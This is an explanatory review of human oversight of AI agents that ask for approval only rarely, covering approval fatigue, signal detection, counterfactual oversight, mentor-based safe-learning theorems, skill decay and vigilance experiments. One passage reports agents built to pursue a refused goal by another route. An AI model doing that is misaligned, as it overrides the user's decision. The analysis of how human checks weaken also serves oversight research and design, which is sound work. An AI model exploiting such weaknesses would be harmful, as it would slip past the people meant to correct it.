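# Human judgment when an AI system asks for it only rarely

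## What it means for an AI to ask a person only rarely

Some AI systems do most of their work alone and consult a person only occasionally, usually when they are unsure or when a mistake would be serious. Each such request is a query, and the overseer is the person who answers it and whose answer the system follows. Some queries ask for permission ("may I do this?") and others ask for a classification ("what is this?"). This arrangement is a compromise that avoids having a person confirm every step, which would take up most of the time the system saves, but still leaves someone in a position to stop the system.

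Suppose the manager of a small firm gives an AI agent (a program that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line) the job of moving ten years of client files from an old server to a new one. For four hours the agent copies folders, renames duplicates, and repairs some broken links without asking the manager anything. Then it sends a message to the manager's phone, saying that the copy is complete and asking whether it may erase the old server. The erasure would be the agent's first action that nobody could reverse.

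Real products work much like this. The coding agents in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an environment for running scientific computations, edit files inside the user's project without asking but always ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has switched off confirmations for routine commands. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the same split more generally, with a compulsory stop before any high-risk, irreversible or costly step. Designers have been moving from many permission prompts to few, partly because people who see too many start to approve them by reflex, which *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". In theoretical work, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed building AI systems around occasional human judgments.

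One reason to involve a person, even when the system judges about as well, is that people and models tend to go wrong on different cases. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 safety-related questions to people and to AI models. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and the model Sonnet got 65.3%, but on 12.7% of all the questions the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Asking a person about the right cases could therefore, in principle, catch many errors. The researchers also describe the human at the end of the chain as "fast becoming the weak link".

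### What a good answer needs

The manager has to notice the message. How much this matters depends on what the agent does when it gets no reply. If it waits for an explicit yes, an unread query only delays the work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also describes a notice that gives the user perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, after which the agent goes ahead even if the user never saw the notice.

She then has to understand the situation after four hours spent on something else. She may need to know whether the agent skipped a folder, or whether anyone is still saving files to the old server. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this situational awareness as a condition of any safe handover from an AI system to a person. The query may not give her this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 290 reports by cause, and 31 of them involved approval prompts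 that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script named "setup" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Even if she opens the log, she still needs the skill to tell a complete copy from one in which three hundred documents arrived empty.

Last, she must be willing to say no, which means halting a nearly finished job over a suspicion that may turn out to be wrong. Her willingness depends partly on the organisation around her. Data & Society (2026) advises companies to assign oversight only together with the time, training, authority and expertise needed to intervene meaningfully. Her willingness may also depend on whether saying no has any effect. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a user refuses a request. A user who objected to the whole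 idea, rather than to one command, may therefore find the agent pursuing it by other means.

These requirements can fail separately, and a fix for one failure may do nothing for another. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) distinguish between an expert who has lost track of the current situation, a reviewer who defers to an automated aid, and a reviewer whose competence has faded. For example, a better summary of the last four hours helps the expert but does little for a reviewer who can no longer read a log.

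### Four kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean several things, and people often conflate them when they argue about oversight. The overseer may seldom receive a query. She may receive queries all day but rarely one that she should refuse. A query may involve a kind of case she has hardly ever seen. Or answering well may require a skill she hardly ever uses.

The query rate can be measured per AI system or per overseer, and the two rates can differ enormously. Suppose an agent asks for permission once a fortnight. A manager who runs only that agent gets 26 queries a year. A reviewer at a large company who covers 500 such agents gets 500 queries every ten working days, or 50 a day, so the reviewer's work is steady and repetitive even though each agent rarely asks.

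Prevalence is the share of cases in which the thing to be found is present. For permission queries, it is the share the overseer should refuse, which is separate from how often the AI asks. If prevalence is 1%, the reviewer with 50 queries a day should refuse about one every two days, and the manager with 26 queries a year should refuse about one every four years. In that time, the manager may forget that she can refuse.

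Asking less often can easily raise prevalence, the share of bad actions among those the system asks about. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them bad. If it asks about all 1,000, prevalence is 1%. If it asks only about the 50 that look most doubtful, and those include 8 of the bad ones, prevalence is 16%. The overseer then has a twentieth as many actions to review and a much better reason to pay attention to each, though she never sees the other 2 bad actions. This benefit depends on how well the system's uncertainty tracks its errors, and the evidence suggests it does so only moderately well. When Shi and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. A system that asks when it is unsure will therefore ask about many sound actions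 and fail to ask about some bad ones.

A reviewer can also meet an unfamiliar case that calls for a skill she uses often, or a familiar case that calls for one she rarely uses. The reviewer with 50 queries a day may never have seen a request to delete files that a court has ordered the company to keep, although she weighs deletions every morning. Someone who approves server erasures daily from the agent's own summary knows such cases well but gets no practice at inspecting a disk without that summary.

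Psychologists and engineers have studied each of these conditions, mostly in people who were not answering an AI system's queries. The four most relevant bodies of work are on how people watch for occasional signals over long periods, search for rare targets, supervise automation, and keep or lose skills they do not use.

| What is rare | Research that bears on it | Main difference from an AI query |
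|---|---|---|
| Being asked at all | Supervised automation; long watches | A watcher must spot the signal unprompted; a query announces itself |
| "No" as the right answer | Rare targets; long watches | The target is usually something to see, such as an object in an image, and seldom a plan to evaluate |
| This kind of case | Rare targets; supervised automation | Experimenters can list the possible targets or faults in advance |
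| Use of the skill | Unused skills | The work mostly concerns skills that people once mastered; an overseer may never have learned to check an agent |

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The percentage of right answers is not an adequate score for comparing overseers. If 1% of queries should get a no, an overseer who says yes to everything scores 99%.

Signal detection theory provides a better score. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. When an AI asks for permission, the "signal" is a reason to refuse. Stopping a bad action is a hit, letting one pass is a miss, and stopping a good action is a false alarm. The overseer's hit rate is the share of bad actions that she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of good actions that she stops.

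The theory assumes that each case leaves the overseer with some degree of suspicion. Bad cases arouse more of it on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some harmless requests look more suspicious than some ruinous ones. She says no whenever her suspicion exceeds a certain level, called her criterion. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between her average suspicion for bad cases and the average for good ones, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that she cannot tell bad cases from good ones.

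Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (z of 50% is 0, z of 84% is about 1) and c locates the criterion. At c = 0 she leans neither way. A positive c means that she wants more evidence before she refuses.

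Now take one overseer under two conditions. In the first she stops 93% of bad actions and 5% of good ones:

d′ = 1.476 − (−1.645) = 3.12, and c = 0.08

In the second she stops 70% of bad actions and 0.5% of good ones:

d′ = 0.524 − (−2.576) = 3.10, and c = 1.03

The false-alarm rates are made up for this example. Her misses have risen from 7% to 30% only because she has become more reluctant to say no. She still discriminates as well as she did before.

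That reluctance isn't careless. Suppose she answers 1,000 queries, of which 10 are bad. With the lower criterion, she misses fewer than 1 of the 10 and halts about 50 good actions. With the higher one, she misses 3 and halts about 5 good actions. That is roughly 50 errors against 8, so she is right to demand more evidence if all errors are equally harmful. The lower criterion is better only if one miss does more harm than about 19 false alarms, which is often true when nobody can undo the step. The manager loses an afternoon to a false alarm, whereas the firm could lose its records if she misses a bad action. But the overseer has to feel that difference in harm when she answers, despite her long experience of queries that turned out to be fine.

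The distinction also determines which remedy could work. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change of criterion. Measures that correct a criterion would fail if the inspectors had lost the ability to see the faults. Similarly, reminding an overseer how serious a miss would be may lower her criterion, but it won't teach her to read a log.

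d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both good and bad cases, with the same spread in each. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption "particularly suspect", and testing it requires graded answers, such as confidence ratings, rather than yes-or-no answers. Two matching values of d′, each from a single pair of rates, are therefore weaker evidence of unchanged ability than they seem. Rare events also produce small samples, which make d′ less reliable. An overseer who has met two bad queries and stopped both has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds half a case to the count of hits and one to the count of bad cases (and likewise for false alarms), which brings her hit rate to 83%. If she had missed one of the two, the corrected rate would be 50%, so a single answer changes it by 33 percentage points.

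### Does asking less often buy better answers?

Asking a person less often could plausibly make her answers more careful or make them worse. Someone who hears from an agent once a fortnight can spend twenty minutes on its query, and has had no chance to form a habit of approving automatically. But she also comes to the query unprepared, perhaps without having judged anything similar for months, and her only guide to what this request is likely to be is a run of harmless ones.

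The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published a paper that shows how open the matter is. In 2026 Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, named five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI:

- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- their values differ and remain in dispute
- they can attend to only so much material, and get through only so much of it
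- they are poor at thinking through what would have happened otherwise
- they can check work only as far as their own expertise reaches

The argument for asking less is that human attention is scarce, but asking less plausibly makes several of the other bottlenecks worse. If judgement depends on context, an overseer who meets each query without context may judge poorly. If verification depends on expertise, she needs some way to maintain hers. The list of bottlenecks alone doesn't show whether these effects outweigh the benefit of saving attention.

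AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats much of this as unsolved. It describes how a human auditor might face a stream of data that is "nearly all fine", which makes it hard to stay attentive, and it includes a call for work on remedies. Asking a person only rarely is meant mainly to allow more time per answer, but the agenda leaves open whether more time to reflect helps or hurts when people rate AI outputs for training, given that slower raters produce fewer ratings.

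*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and then saw a prompt only where a rule called for one. For the rest, an AI model reviewed the actions. The rule-writers saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18.0, and they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than participants who reviewed every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through under their rules.

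Low prevalence can't explain that result, since 7 of the 13 actions that the rules covered were overreach. We can't attribute it to the smaller number of prompts either, because the designs differed in several ways and Yan compares them only as wholes. Eleven prompts in a single sitting is also far more frequent than one a fortnight.

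## What formal models of asking for help assume about the person

Paul Christiano's proposal in *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post on the explanatory website Arbital, goes much further than an agent that asks once a fortnight. He imagines a system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery and makes far more decisions than anyone could follow. Each time the system needs human feedback, it tosses a biased coin that, in his example, comes up heads 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 decisions. It sends the case and the relevant context to a person only if the coin lands heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would have said on heads and acts on that prediction.

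Nobody waits for the answer, so the overseer can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds. Christiano expects this to reduce human error, because people make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think. He even suggests that a whole democracy could serve as the overseer. A companion post, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the randomness also matters. If the system can't predict which cases will go to the person, those cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must also behave well on the others.

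However, random selection gives the person a smaller share of bad decisions to review than asking only about doubtful cases would. If 1% of all decisions are bad, about 1% of the queries will involve a bad decision.

Christiano sees two reasons not to reduce the probability of asking to zero. The system needs some real answers to learn from, and the human needs to stay "sharp", since someone who does the job once a century may have forgotten how to do it. He calls the second "a very weak requirement" because it applies to the person, not to each machine. One person could serve thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions each day, or even each month.

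The arithmetic works for a large operation. If 1,000 machines each make 500 decisions a day and refer 0.001% of them, a reviewer gets five queries a day. But pooling the machines doesn't change the share of queries that involve bad decisions. If that share is 1%, she would still see a bad decision only about once in 20 working days. Christiano also writes that overseers would not need extensive training in advance, because they can learn about a decision when the query arrives. That is plausible for the facts of a case, but less so for the skill of judging them. His post is a design sketch and offers no data on how much practice a person needs to maintain that skill.

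He concedes that a system that predicts people poorly will make errors that a person present would have caught. He argues that with a very good predictor, any failure comes either from the predictor or from something that human oversight would also have got wrong. The design can therefore guarantee, at best, results as good as the person's own judgement, and most of the theorems researchers have since proved have the same limit.

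### Learning from a mentor without a fatal mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that has to learn while it acts, in a world where some mistakes are irreparable. At each of T steps the agent sees a situation x and either picks an action y or queries a "mentor", their word for the overseer, who shows what she would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that the action avoids catastrophe at that step, if none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps:

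μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T)

Small risks at each step lower a product much more than they lower an average. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 steps.

The mentor has a fixed policy, written π^m, which gives one action for each situation. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own:

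R_T = ∏ μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ∏ μ_t(x_t, y_t)

The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to carry an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and his co-authors assume what they call local generalization:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side of the inequality is the change in safety when the agent, in situation x, takes the action that the mentor would choose in situation x′. This change can be at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if the manager would approve erasing one server after it has been fully copied, the same answer should be nearly as safe for a nearly identical server.

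That assumption is not enough by itself. The proof uses a world where each step carries little risk. Suppose, for illustration, that all possible situations lie on a line of length 1, cut into 10,000 sections, and that each section has its own right action, unrelated to its neighbours'. The agent meets a million situations and makes 1,000 queries, so at least 9,000 sections never receive one. In those sections the agent can only guess, and about half its guesses are wrong. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries on average a one in 40,000 chance of catastrophe, but about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent roughly one chance in 77,000 of avoiding it. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. In general, if an algorithm's query rate falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows.

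The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of rules, simple enough for ordinary learning methods. The agent keeps a weighted collection of candidate policies and shifts weight towards those that match the mentor's answers. It queries her occasionally at random, and whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which she chose the action it is considering. Under these conditions, regret and query rate both go to zero as T grows.

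The query rate may go to zero slowly. When a single number is enough to describe a situation, the upper bound on the rate over T steps shrinks like T^(−1/6), ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is one query in ten after a million steps, and it takes 10³⁰ steps to reach Christiano's 0.001%. An agent might manage with fewer queries, but the theorem does not show that queries as rare as Christiano's are enough.

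*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds where an action can permanently close off later options. Regret is the difference between the mentor's and the agent's expected total reward when both start from the same state. It therefore includes rewards the agent can no longer earn because of an early mistake, even if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. Average regret per step and the query rate still go to zero, even with infinitely many possible states.

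### If the mentor gets worse

All of Plaut's guarantees are relative to the mentor. The 2024 paper states that the meaning of a regret bound "depends on the quality of the mentor". If the mentor is almost sure to cause a catastrophe, an agent can cause one too and still have almost no regret. The paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no such mentor exists.

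A fixed policy also rules out skill decay by definition. The mentor's answer depends only on the situation, so it would be the same whether the agent last asked yesterday or a year ago. If a real overseer's judgment gets worse as queries become rarer, the theorem does not apply to her.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows for a mentor whose behaviour is less constant. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until they cover a set share of its belief, say 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It tends to query the mentor when she seems likely to do better than that worst case. Her policy may depend on the whole history, so she could get worse over time. Cohen and Hutter prove that, even then, the value of the agent's policy approaches at least the value of hers, while the probability of a query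 goes to zero. But the agent only has to match the mentor as she is at that point, so the standard drops if she gets worse. They also prove that a cautious enough agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a given class, though the mentor still might. The agent is idealised, and its calculations are intractable in general.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) assumes that the advisor never takes an action that ruins the long-term future and has at least a small chance of taking the best one. Under these assumptions, the agent can outdo a mediocre advisor and approach the best possible performance. It also needs few queries, only about ten times as many when the planning horizon is 10,000 times longer. However, the proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and the algorithm relies heavily on the advisor's safety. Once she takes an action,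 the algorithm discards every hypothesis under which that action would be ruinous in that state. A single bad answer from an advisor who was out of practice could therefore leave the agent certain that a ruinous action is safe.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns from several mentors and eventually does at least as well as each of them almost all the time. The result still measures the agent against its mentors.

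These theorems also assume that the mentor chooses an action herself, whereas an overseer who gets a permission query ("may I do this?") has to find any fault in somebody else's plan. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor might not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never stumble into it herself.

Suppose an agent makes one million decisions and 1,000 queries, and each answer steers about 1,000 decisions. If 1% of the answers are wrong, those 10 answers misguide about 10,000 decisions. If the overseer's judgment declines and 10% are wrong, 100 answers misguide about 100,000 decisions. An agent that copies her perfectly has zero regret in either case.

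Halving the number of queries would not change these totals if her error rate stayed the same, because each answer would guide twice as many decisions. But if the longer gaps raised her error rate from 1% to 2%, the agent would make 500 fewer queries and wrong answers would guide 10,000 more decisions. The example treats every answer as final. A system that combined many answers could correct scattered mistakes, but not a general drift towards saying yes.

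Researchers on "learning to defer" train a classifier together with a rule for passing cases to a person, usually whenever she is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They have begun to drop the assumption that her accuracy is constant. In Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, it depends on how many cases she has handled in the current session. In one of their settings, her accuracy starts at 80%, rises to 95% as she warms up, and then falls towards 50% as she tires. The count restarts with every session, so the length of the gap between sessions has no effect in this model. But a person who received only one case per session would always answer it at the starting accuracy, which is 80% in that setting.

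*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the expert's accuracy change in any pattern, and the system tracks it using her recent record of right and wrong answers. The system can observe that record only for cases it passed to her, so if it rarely asks, it has little evidence about whether she is still reliable. Both groups used simulated experts, so their results concern the deferral rules and not how real people change.

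### Skill that depends on use

In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes fails. Their trained skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training renews it, and both cost money. The organisation chooses how much skill to maintain so as to minimise its total cost, including the expected harm from missed errors.

The model combines the sources of evidence by adding up squared values of d′:

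d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is what people can detect without special training, K is their trained skill, and G is what the checker contributes. Extra evidence usually helps less when there is already plenty of it. A better checker therefore lowers the value of each additional unit of skill while the checker is working, and the organisation pays for less skill. Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in their checkers, all with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

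| Checker | Trained skill (K) | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (G = 2.25) | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle (G = 6.25) | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best (G = 16) | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the best checker fails, its users have a d′ of √(0.25 + 0.48), or 0.85, and catch 21.5% of errors. People with no training for the task would catch 12.6%. The fall from 75.0% to 21.5% is the difference between two organisations at the start of an interruption, not a change in one organisation over time.

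The organisation with the best checker foresees the loss of skill and accepts it, because over the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, the organisation with the best checker does worse, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest.

A query can resemble the start of an interruption if the AI system asks because its own judgement is no longer good enough. This comparison is an inference, since Gan and Gan model a checker that breaks down, not one that asks for help. If it holds, the figure for the first moment of the interruption matters most. Staff in the model rebuild their skill from that moment until the interruption ends, but an overseer who answers one query and then hears nothing for weeks has no such chance.

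Gan and Gan chose their parameters for illustration, so 21.5% is not an estimate for any real workplace. They assume that everyone notices when the checker fails and that nobody times errors to coincide with the failure. Their model leaves out whether staff understand the current situation and whether they defer too readily to a working checker. The effect can also reverse if a weak checker is paired with a very strict limit on false alarms, because more evidence of one kind then makes the other kind more useful. Studies of people would be needed to find out whether real skills fade like this, and Gan and Gan propose tests with planted errors to measure it.

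A simpler model seems to contradict Christiano directly. *The Institutional Window* (2026) presents a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. People learn from the AI's failures when they are engaged in the work, and lose skill when they are not. To keep their skill from falling, they must stay engaged in at least this share of it:

h_min = γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed of learning and γ is the speed of forgetting. With hypothetical values of φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, the required share is 33% when the AI fails in 10% of cases, 83% when it fails in 1%, and 98% when it fails in 0.1%. The better the AI, the less its users learn from each hour of engagement. Checking correct outputs may teach something as well, but the paradox disappears only if it teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

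That is a substantial requirement. The two positions are still compatible, because the formula concerns a share of the person's work rather than of the machines' decisions. A reviewer who spends all day making full, independent judgements for thousands of machines meets the requirement, however rarely each machine asks. The manager who gets 26 queries a year does not, unless the rest of her job exercises the same skill.

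### Effort that depends on the error rate

A skilled overseer may still decide that checking carefully isn't worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call one version of this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to a summary of their work in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. An organisation might then rationally choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

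Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and catches any error, and her employer pays her a bonus for every correct result. If she skips the check, she still gets the bonus whenever the AI was right, so checking is worthwhile for her only if the bonus multiplied by the AI's error rate is at least $1. The bonus must therefore be at least $10 when the AI errs in 10% of cases, $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%, and the employer has to pay it in nearly every case.

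Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate schemes based only on accuracy may cost less, but their cost still grows without limit as p approaches zero. With planted queries, the incentive to check no longer depends on p. If 5% of cases contain a deliberate error and the reviewer earns $20 for each one she corrects, a check is worth $1 to her on average, however good the AI is.

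These results assume a reviewer who knows the error rate and weighs only money against effort, so they cannot show how much a conscientious professional would neglect. The remedy assumes that the reviewer can't tell planted cases from real ones. The relevant error rate is the one among the cases she reviews, so she needs less incentive to stay attentive when a system asks mainly about doubtful actions than under Christiano's random selection.

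Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives how long a person should check an AI's draft if she wants to minimise total time, including the time that somebody later spends on any error she missed. If a draft contains an error, the average time needed to find it is κ minutes. An error costs R minutes to repair if she finds it and c minutes if she doesn't. The best checking time, for an AI with error rate q, is

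V = κ ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

and zero if q is below the threshold q†. In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. She should then spend about 12 minutes on a draft when the AI errs 10% of the time, under a minute at 1%, and no time at all at 0.5%. Above the threshold, a better AI saves her time but lets no fewer errors through. She checks just enough that about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error, whatever the AI's error rate.

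If a missed error would waste 1,000 hours instead of 10, as losing a firm's records might, the best checking time at a 1% error rate rises from under a minute to about 24 minutes. So under this model, a sensible overseer would not approve an irreversible action with little checking just because the AI is usually right. But she would check too little if she trusted the AI too much. In the original example, an overseer who thinks the AI errs 1% of the time when it really errs 10% of the time checks for less than a minute and passes ten times as many errors as she should. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise models how workers' misjudgement of an AI's ability affects their effort, and so whether a better AI improves the joint result. A long run of harmless queries could cause that kind of misjudgement.

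Lijo tested two of the predictions on AI reviewers, not people. When the reviewer received the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but it switched between checking nothing and checking everything, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

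The formula also assumes that a person always finds errors at the same speed. Suppose lack of practice doubled κ from 5 minutes to 10, with Lijo's other figures unchanged. At a 10% error rate, the overseer should then check for about 18 minutes instead of 12, and would still let through twice as many errors. At a 1% error rate, the threshold would rise above the AI's error rate, so under the formula she should not check at all.

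## Experiments on watching for rare signals and rare automation failures

The models above take a person's speed and reliability as given. Psychologists began measuring them because of a wartime problem. British airborne radar observers, who were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, missed more and more submarines as their patrols over the Bay of Biscay went on. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test. His subjects watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported its rare double steps.

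*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies book chapter, reports that signal detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Later experiments found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in a great variety of tasks. The historical review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that each presented about 30 signals an hour. Even at the start, watchers detected only 67% to 85% of signals, and after 80 minutes or more they detected between just over 50% and 75%. *Predicting Human Performance III*, which pooled data on simple visual signals, found that the decline was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes.

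Mackworth also looked for remedies. A telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decline, and so did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes prevented most of the decline.

### Worse judgement, more reluctance, or looking away

Detections can fall because a watcher's sensitivity (d′) drops or because her criterion rises. For decades, most of the evidence supported the criterion explanation. John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed the experiments in 1977 and found that watchers consistently became stricter over time. Sensitivity often did not fall, and when it did, it fell by about 20%.

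In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, See and colleagues instead found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions. The fall from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of random variation, had a mean of 0.73 and a median of 0.55.

The size of the loss depended on the event rate, the number of things a watcher has to judge per minute, including harmless ones. The rate mattered most in two kinds of task. When people compared a physical feature, such as brightness, with a standard they had to remember, the predicted loss rose from almost nothing at 5 events a minute to about 1.0 at 60. When they looked for a symbol and had everything they needed in view, it rose from almost nothing to about 0.5 over the same range. In the other tasks, losses were slightly smaller at higher event rates. The reviewer who gets 50 queries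 in an eight-hour day handles about one every ten minutes, roughly a fiftieth of the slowest rate in this analysis, so these results are very weak evidence about her performance.

*The vigilance decrement* raises a third possibility, that people stop looking. Suppose that while a watcher is looking, she catches 80% of signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless events. Her d′ is 2.49 and her criterion is 0.40. If she now looks away a quarter of the time, her hit rate falls to 60% and her false-alarm rate to 3.75%. The formulas then give a d′ of 2.03 and a criterion of 0.76, as if she had become less perceptive and more reluctant to report signals, although she judged every event she saw just as she did before.

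A query from an AI system makes the overseer look, so it would eliminate the third kind of decline, but it would not by itself change how much evidence she wants before she says no.

### Exhaustion or drifting attention

Researchers have long disagreed about why watchers get worse over time. The older view is that watching is so undemanding that people become drowsy or their thoughts drift. The rival view is that watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. Grier and colleagues (2003) argue for the rival view, citing studies in which watchers rated the task's mental workload as high on a standard questionnaire.

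Those scores make it hard to argue that watching is restful. They don't show whether watchers tire or their attention drifts, because someone struggling to concentrate on a dull dial would also report effort. Drifting attention seems to explain better than fatigue why Mackworth's telephone call helped. A half-hour break gives a tired mind time to recover, but the call helped even though it gave the watcher more to do.

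If exhaustion made people less able to recognise a signal, their sensitivity (d′) should fall. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, conclude that in their task, a continuous stream of items, the criterion (people's willingness to respond) shifted instead. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* explains that such a shift can look like a loss of sensitivity, so earlier studies may have misread it. See and colleagues' average of 0.73 may therefore overstate how much ability watchers lose.

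A rising criterion fits the simpler explanation that people learn during the watch how rare the signals are and adjust to it. Neither of the other two explanations fits it especially well.

### What a low signal rate teaches

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, tested how the frequency of targets affects detection. Every two seconds for 40 minutes, people saw a row of six disks and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. Targets appeared in 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the displays, depending on the group, so the first group saw about 24 targets in the session and the last saw 432. Groups with more targets detected a larger share of them and also raised more false alarms. Over the session, people became less willing to report a target (a stricter criterion), most of all where targets were rare, while their ability to distinguish targets from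 non-targets (d′) stayed about the same.

Detection can decline even when signals are not very rare. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and had to respond to any that stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds instead of 0.8. These targets made up 10% to 20% of the images, and detection still fell steadily.

In 1964 Colquhoun and Baddeley reported that people who first practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who first practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in that test. Several other groups later found the same. This suggests that part of the vigilance decrement comes from the training. If practice contains more signals than the watch does, people expect too many at first and then adjust.

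The effect would probably be the opposite for an overseer. The manager's first dozen queries are likely to be harmless, and they train her whether or not anyone intended them to. If the laboratory result carries over, the reluctance she learned from them would persist even after the agent has moved on to riskier work. This is an inference from sessions of about an hour, and nobody in these experiments had to remember a signal rate for months.

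The laboratory tasks are also much simpler than reading an agent's plan. When Adams and his associates had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, performance declined little or not at all even after several hours, though people still missed many signals. But Jerison found that people watching three displays began to decline from the first signal. Nobody has a good account of which kinds of complexity help, so it would be rash to assume either that difficult queries keep an overseer alert or that they tire her.

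### When the automation usually catches the fault

Unlike Mackworth's watchers, people who supervise automation usually have other tasks, and a machine that handles most of the faults gives them a reason to attend to those instead. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) reported an experiment on this situation in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*.

Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

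The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants, and 9 of the 16 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers expected constant reliability to lead people to form a lasting opinion of the computer early on and to check it less.

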